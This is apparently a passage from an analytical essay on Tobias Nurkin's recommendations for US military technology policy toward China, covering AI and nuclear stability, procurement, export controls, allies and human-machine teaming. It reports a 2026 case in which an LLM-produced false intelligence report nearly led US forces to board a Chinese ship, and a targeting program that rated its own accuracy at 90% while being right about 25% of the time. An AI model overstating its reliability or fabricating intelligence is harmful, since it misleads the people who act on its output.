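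A small improvement in finding missiles could greatly reduce a country's ability to retaliate. If China had 100 missiles able to reach the United States, an American strike that destroyed 90 would leave ten, while one that destroyed 99 would leave a single missile, which missile defences might stop. This is Nurkin's argument about pre-emption with the countries reversed and AI in a central role. A Chinese leader who expected to lose the missiles would have reason to move them out early in a crisis, or to launch them on a warning that might be false.

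Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could allow the United States to cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". Their estimate is poor evidence of American plans, and faster analysis could even give a president more time to think. But Chinese leaders who believe the estimate will probably plan for a faster American attack.

China is already making its missiles harder to destroy. According to Stanciuc, it has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. Forecasters widely expect its arsenal to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. More survivable forces should improve stability by making Beijing less nervous about a first strike, but the build-up also worries Washington. Perry World House lists that concern among the main obstacles to extending New START,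 the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces until it expired in February 2026.

### Could better sensing prevent a war?

AI might also make war less likely. Governments consider striking first partly because they fear a surprise attack. If satellites and software could reliably show that the other side was not loading ships or preparing missiles, a government would estimate a lower chance of attack and be less likely to cross the threshold in the example above. The *PLA Daily* writers in Takagi's survey expect AI to give commanders a fast, accurate picture of the battlefield, and some think it will eventually work out an enemy's intentions. They were writing about winning battles, but the same knowledge could calm a government that wrongly expected an attack.

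Sensors good enough to reassure Washington about Chinese missiles would also help it target them. A photograph can show a launcher leaving its shelter without showing whether the crew is on exercise or about to fire. An opponent can also plant false data, as several of Takagi's authors warned.

A recent American mistake shows how AI can make misjudgement worse. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship and came close to boarding it, writes Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China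 War*.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) bases its account on four anonymous sources, and a person made the mistake together with the software. Biddle's view that the incident could have led to human extinction is exaggerated. A forced boarding would have caused a serious crisis, but a nuclear war would have taken many more decisions on both sides. Even so, the incident is evidence against the hope that more AI will simply mean fewer errors. Better sensing probably helps most in peacetime, when analysts have weeks to check a finding, and least in a crisis, when a false report can set forces moving within hours.

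### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In a January 2021 interview, Nurkin said that "some agreement" about how emerging technologies should be used could be very helpful in countering their worse applications, according to Atlantic Council's *Nurkin discusses the Five Revolutions on Armada International podcast* (2021). The United States and China took a step toward such agreement in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

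Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen that November, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes a narrower commitment, that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and adds that neither side has explained how this would work.

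This is the kind of agreement Nurkin had in mind, but it would do little about the dangers described above. A human analyst was involved in the false report about the Chinese ship, and an officer with 90 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved too. Outsiders would struggle to check whether either country had kept its word. The agreement also wouldn't stop the United States from using AI to look for Chinese missiles.

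Perry World House is more hopeful about further deals. It suggests that governments may cooperate more easily on questions involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other AI or nuclear questions, and it is looking for measures that Beijing might accept. The September channel may prove more useful than the November promise. If such a channel had existed in the spring, Washington could have asked Beijing about the ship's cargo before preparing to board, provided Washington was willing to reveal what it suspected.

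## What does he want the United States and its allies to do?

Most of Nurkin's advice concerns steps the United States can take without China's agreement. In *Implications of China's Military Modernization*, his February 2018 testimony, he wanted Washington to invest in particular weapons and technologies, keep the most sensitive ones from China, and buy new equipment faster. His Atlantic Council papers of 2019 to 2023 develop this advice and include much more about allies and how people should work with AI.

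### What to build

Nurkin thought the United States had lost ground in some areas through neglect. He quoted William Conley, a Pentagon official responsible for electronic warfare, on "twenty-five years of inattention" to that field. Nurkin recommended picking the contests that mattered most, such as those under the sea and in space, and working out what each required. He listed eight capabilities: unmanned vehicles, cheap air and missile defences, hypersonic glide vehicles, reusable rockets, very small satellites, navigation that works without GPS, adaptive electronic warfare, and better sensors.

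Several of these address problems he described elsewhere in the testimony. For example, a laser runs on electricity, so its crew could fire at a swarm of cheap drones without using up expensive missiles.

He also named five supporting technologies. AI and data analysis came first, because drone swarms, cognitive electronic warfare and faster decisions all depend on them. The others were power and energy storage, information security, advanced materials, and advanced manufacturing. The railgun, which launches a projectile with electromagnetic force, shows why these technologies matter. It needed about 25 megawatts of power, and only Zumwalt-class destroyers could supply that much. Nurkin saw the problem but kept railguns on his list. The US Navy stopped developing its railgun in 2021, partly because of tight budgets and the difficulty of fitting the weapon to its ships.

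In 2019, Nurkin and Rodriguez mostly prioritized software. They wanted AI that could detect deepfakes and cyberattacks, sort intelligence, improve training, and predict when equipment would need repair, along with autonomous vehicles that could work with people. They also wanted a task force, under a chief data scientist reporting to the president, to clean and combine the government's scattered data. They based their case partly on a forecast that China would hold 28% of the world's data by 2025 and the United States 18%. But the case for the proposal doesn't depend on that forecast, because good maintenance records will help the Air Force predict engine failures however much data China has.

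### Keeping technology from China

In 2018 Nurkin proposed that the US government set up working groups drawn from several industries. They would identify the technologies that most needed protection, then write guidelines to help companies judge the risks consistently and anticipate theft. The groups needed to span industries because a carmaker working on sensors may not think of itself as a defence supplier. He also wanted American officials to reach a common understanding with allies, especially in Asia, of how China acquires technology.

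Nurkin and Rodriguez went further the following year, supporting limits on transfers of AI technology and source code, stronger protection of intellectual property, and a Pentagon programme to find investors without ties to adversaries. They thought many companies outside the defence industry didn't fully understand what their work in China could mean for national security.

Better information would help such companies, but probably not enough. A company may understand the risk and still accept it, because it keeps the profits from its Chinese business while most of the harm would fall on the American military. Guidelines can't do much about that unless the government attaches rewards or penalties to them.

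### Buying it faster

Nurkin's main procurement recommendation in 2018 was that the Pentagon refine and expand its use of Other Transaction Authorities, which let it make agreements other than standard contracts or grants. Most federal procurement rules don't apply to these agreements, so the Pentagon and its suppliers can negotiate terms such as who will own the software.

Typically, the Pentagon describes a problem, companies propose solutions, and the Pentagon pays one or more of them to build a prototype. The companies must usually share the cost unless a company that does little traditional defence work plays a significant part. If the Pentagon held a competition at the start and the prototype succeeds, it can order production without another competition. Nurkin called these efforts "initial", although Congress first gave the Pentagon a version of the authority in 1989.

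A fast agreement doesn't guarantee money for production. In *Eye to Eye in AI*, Konaev and Nurkin (2022) found that companies could get Pentagon funding for research and prototypes more easily than before, but still struggled to cross the "valley of death" between a prototype and an established programme. Suppose a start-up finishes a successful prototype in March 2027. The president would normally have sent Congress the budget for fiscal year 2028 by then, so a new programme might have to wait for the 2029 budget, which takes effect in October 2028. The start-up would then have to survive 19 months unless the Pentagon found money elsewhere. Konaev and Nurkin thought fixing this would require Congress to act and could take years.

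They also found that the Pentagon and industry wanted different things. In an IBM survey of 250 technology leaders at defence organizations around the world, only about a third saw significant value in AI for military logistics, one of the Pentagon's top priorities. Start-ups complained that the large contractors resisted working with them, while others thought the start-ups didn't understand how the Pentagon buys technology. Konaev and Nurkin wanted the Pentagon to bring start-ups and large contractors together, since most military AI would have to go into existing aircraft, ships and command systems.

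Some of the delay arises inside the Defense Department and doesn't involve industry. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) blamed a "frozen middle" of fairly senior officers and civilians whose habits and incentives discourage change. In one case they cited, the Army wanted an electronic warfare algorithm the Navy had developed. The Navy laboratory took nine months to approve the transfer, and after 18 months officials decided the agreement between the two services was inadequate. New contracting rules would not have helped, because both services belong to the same department.

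The papers' backers had an interest in some of this advice. The company Accrete AI funded the 2022 paper, and its federal technology chief was one of the reviewers. Lockheed Martin funded the 2023 paper. By then Nurkin was also a partner at One Defense, which Rodriguez had founded and which helps new suppliers enter the defence market. The Atlantic Council says that donors don't determine its reports' conclusions, and the algorithm story came from a Pentagon official. Still, these ties are a reason to be a little more sceptical when such papers urge the Pentagon to buy more, and faster, from companies like these.

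### What allies are for

Nurkin and Rodriguez regarded allies as an American advantage that Washington was wasting. They proposed that the leading democracies meet every year to coordinate technology policy and eventually form a standing alliance. Members could share data, develop systems together, and agree on common standards. European privacy law was one obstacle. They wrote that many in Silicon Valley found it harder to work on AI with European governments and companies than with Chinese ones.

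In *The Five Revolutions*, Nurkin (2020) paid more attention to what the allies wanted. Australia had shifted the focus of its defence strategy from the Middle East to its own region. India had long avoided anything that looked like an alliance against China, but moved closer to the United States, Japan and Australia after violence on its border with China in June 2020. The four countries had revived their security forum, the Quad. That November, Australia joined the other three in the Malabar naval exercise for the first time in 13 years.

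But the four have different problems. Australia and Japan worried about China but depended on trade with it, and their official documents avoided calling it an adversary. India had other border disputes and internal security problems. An American system for finding submarines could be very useful to Australia without helping Indian soldiers in the Himalayas. India also has no defence treaty with the United States, so Washington can't assume India would join a war over Taiwan.

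Nurkin advised the United States and its allies to work towards interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to exchange information and fight together. Say a Japanese destroyer detects a missile heading for an American ship. The Americans can fire using the Japanese radar data only if the two ships use compatible message formats and encryption, and both governments allow the exchange. If AI has identified the missile, the American crew also needs to know how often that software is wrong. Nurkin therefore wanted allies to cooperate on training, technical standards, and the ethics and safety of new technology, as well as equipment. He thought this mattered most in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum.

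In 2022 Konaev and Nurkin suggested joint ethics programmes with NATO and other close allies. They also wanted to explore shared research on trustworthy AI with India, South Africa, Vietnam and Taiwan.

### People working with machines

Nurkin and Siegel wanted the Pentagon to adopt a broader definition of human-machine teaming, a term that often means a pilot directing several drones. They use it for people working with AI or autonomous systems towards a military result. Their definition has four parts: the people, the machines, the interactions between them, and the interfaces they use, such as screens. It therefore includes a program that helps an analyst search satellite images, even though the program has no physical form, and they didn't want the Pentagon to overlook such uses.

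Nurkin and Siegel gave three use cases. In the first, unmanned aircraft enter an area that China is trying to close off, find the defences there and draw fire, while crewed aircraft stay farther away. The drones are "attritable", or cheap enough to lose, but can still cost $2 million to $20 million each. Nurkin's 2018 argument about cost doesn't apply at these prices, because a defender who shot down a $2 million drone with one of the $45,000 missiles from his earlier example would spend far less than the attacker lost. Nurkin and Siegel acknowledged that the losses would be costly and that the United States would need to replace drones quickly.

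The second use is interpreting data. Software can combine information from many sensors, pick out possible targets and recommend a weapon, leaving the decision to a person. Ukrainian forces were already using AI to translate and analyse intercepted Russian communications so that analysts could concentrate on the important messages.

The third is using few ships to watch large areas. The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in the Middle East in 2021 to experiment with unmanned boats and AI. The fleet's commander said each small boat could extend the surveillance network by 30 kilometres. Software learns the normal pattern of activity from the data and flags anything unusual for people to investigate. This was their best evidence, because sailors were using the equipment at sea, though it shows little about how the boats would cope with an enemy trying to sink or jam them.

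Nurkin and Siegel wanted to keep human judgement at the centre of these teams. But they left open when a machine's judgement might override a commander's, so they didn't insist that a person approve every action. They also wanted people to trust the systems the right amount, because too little trust may lead someone to ignore a good warning and too much may lead them to act on an invented one. They thought people would need as much preparation as the machines, and that operators should try to break the technology in realistic conditions to learn where it fails before they depend on it.

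### Where the aims conflict

Nurkin wants the United States to share more with its allies while keeping more from China, but each additional partner gives technology another way to leak. A Chinese arms maker agreed to fund a research centre in Sydney, even though Australia is a US ally. South Africa had held a naval exercise with China and Russia in 2019, before Konaev and Nurkin proposed working with South Africa.

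Nurkin wants the United States to protect selected technologies and persuade its allies to share its view of the danger. That is more sensible than restricting everything. Nurkin and Rodriguez also warned that a complete break between the American and Chinese economies could be disastrous, and they preferred offering allies incentives to relying on threats. They didn't say what Washington should do if an ally understood the risk and still wanted the Chinese money. By their own account, the campaign against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei had mixed results in Europe.

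They also proposed "military-civilian fusion" with "American characteristics", meaning closer ties between the Pentagon, universities and technology companies. If American civilian research feeds more directly into weapons, the government will have reason to restrict more of it, and Chinese students and foreign partners will find it harder to take part. That would reduce the openness that makes American research strong.

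Nurkin's answer is better on speed and testing. Konaev and Nurkin wanted the Pentagon to take more risks in development, but warned that rushing unreliable systems into the field to "one-up" China would backfire. They described an Air Force targeting program that was right about 25% of the time when it had to interpret data from different angles in a 2021 test, though its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. They also wanted testing to continue after a system entered service, because software keeps changing.

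Nurkin and Siegel add that experiments can speed up adoption, since people are more willing to use a system they have tested themselves. This works well when the system passes, but if it fails, somebody has to delay it while a rival may be fielding something similar. Neither paper says how reliable a weapon must be before the military fields it. Nurkin and Siegel also wanted the Pentagon to promote the safety of human-machine teams to Congress and the public, which it should do only after it has the test results.

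Faster adoption is harder to reconcile with Nurkin's worries about stability. In 2018 he wanted the United States to build hypersonic glide vehicles, which he considered destabilizing. In 2023 he and Siegel pointed out that an enemy facing a drone swarm might attack its human controllers far behind the front. They recommended war games and simulations to find such dangers in advance, but someone would still have to decide whether a danger justified giving up a useful weapon. The 2019 strategy comes closest to a limit with its proposal for an international agreement, modelled loosely on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, that would regulate some military uses of AI without necessarily banning them.

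### What Washington has done since

American procurement policy has moved towards Nurkin's position, though many others wanted the same changes and nothing shows that he influenced the shift. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Modernizing Defense Acquisitions and Spurring Innovation in the Defense Industrial Base*, directing the Pentagon to favour commercial products and Other Transaction agreements. That June the Pentagon used an Other Transaction agreement worth up to $200 million to have OpenAI develop prototype AI tools.

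By contrast, in May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office that oversees the Pentagon's operational testing to cut its staff by about half. In his AI strategy of January 2026, he treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. This is close to the attitude Konaev and Nurkin warned against.

The United States has a mixed record on protecting technology and working with allies. Nurkin and Rodriguez had listed semiconductors among the technologies to protect, but in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. The Quad's foreign ministers launched an initiative on critical minerals in Washington in July 2025. It could help all four countries' arms industries, but it won't let their ships share radar data.

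The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. A single command might prevent disputes like the one over the Navy's algorithm, but it could also become another organization that guards its own work. Nurkin and Siegel described a separate task force for unmanned systems in the Middle East and a fleet covering Latin America that put them under its existing staff. They didn't say which worked better, and in 2023 the Latin American effort was only a few months old.
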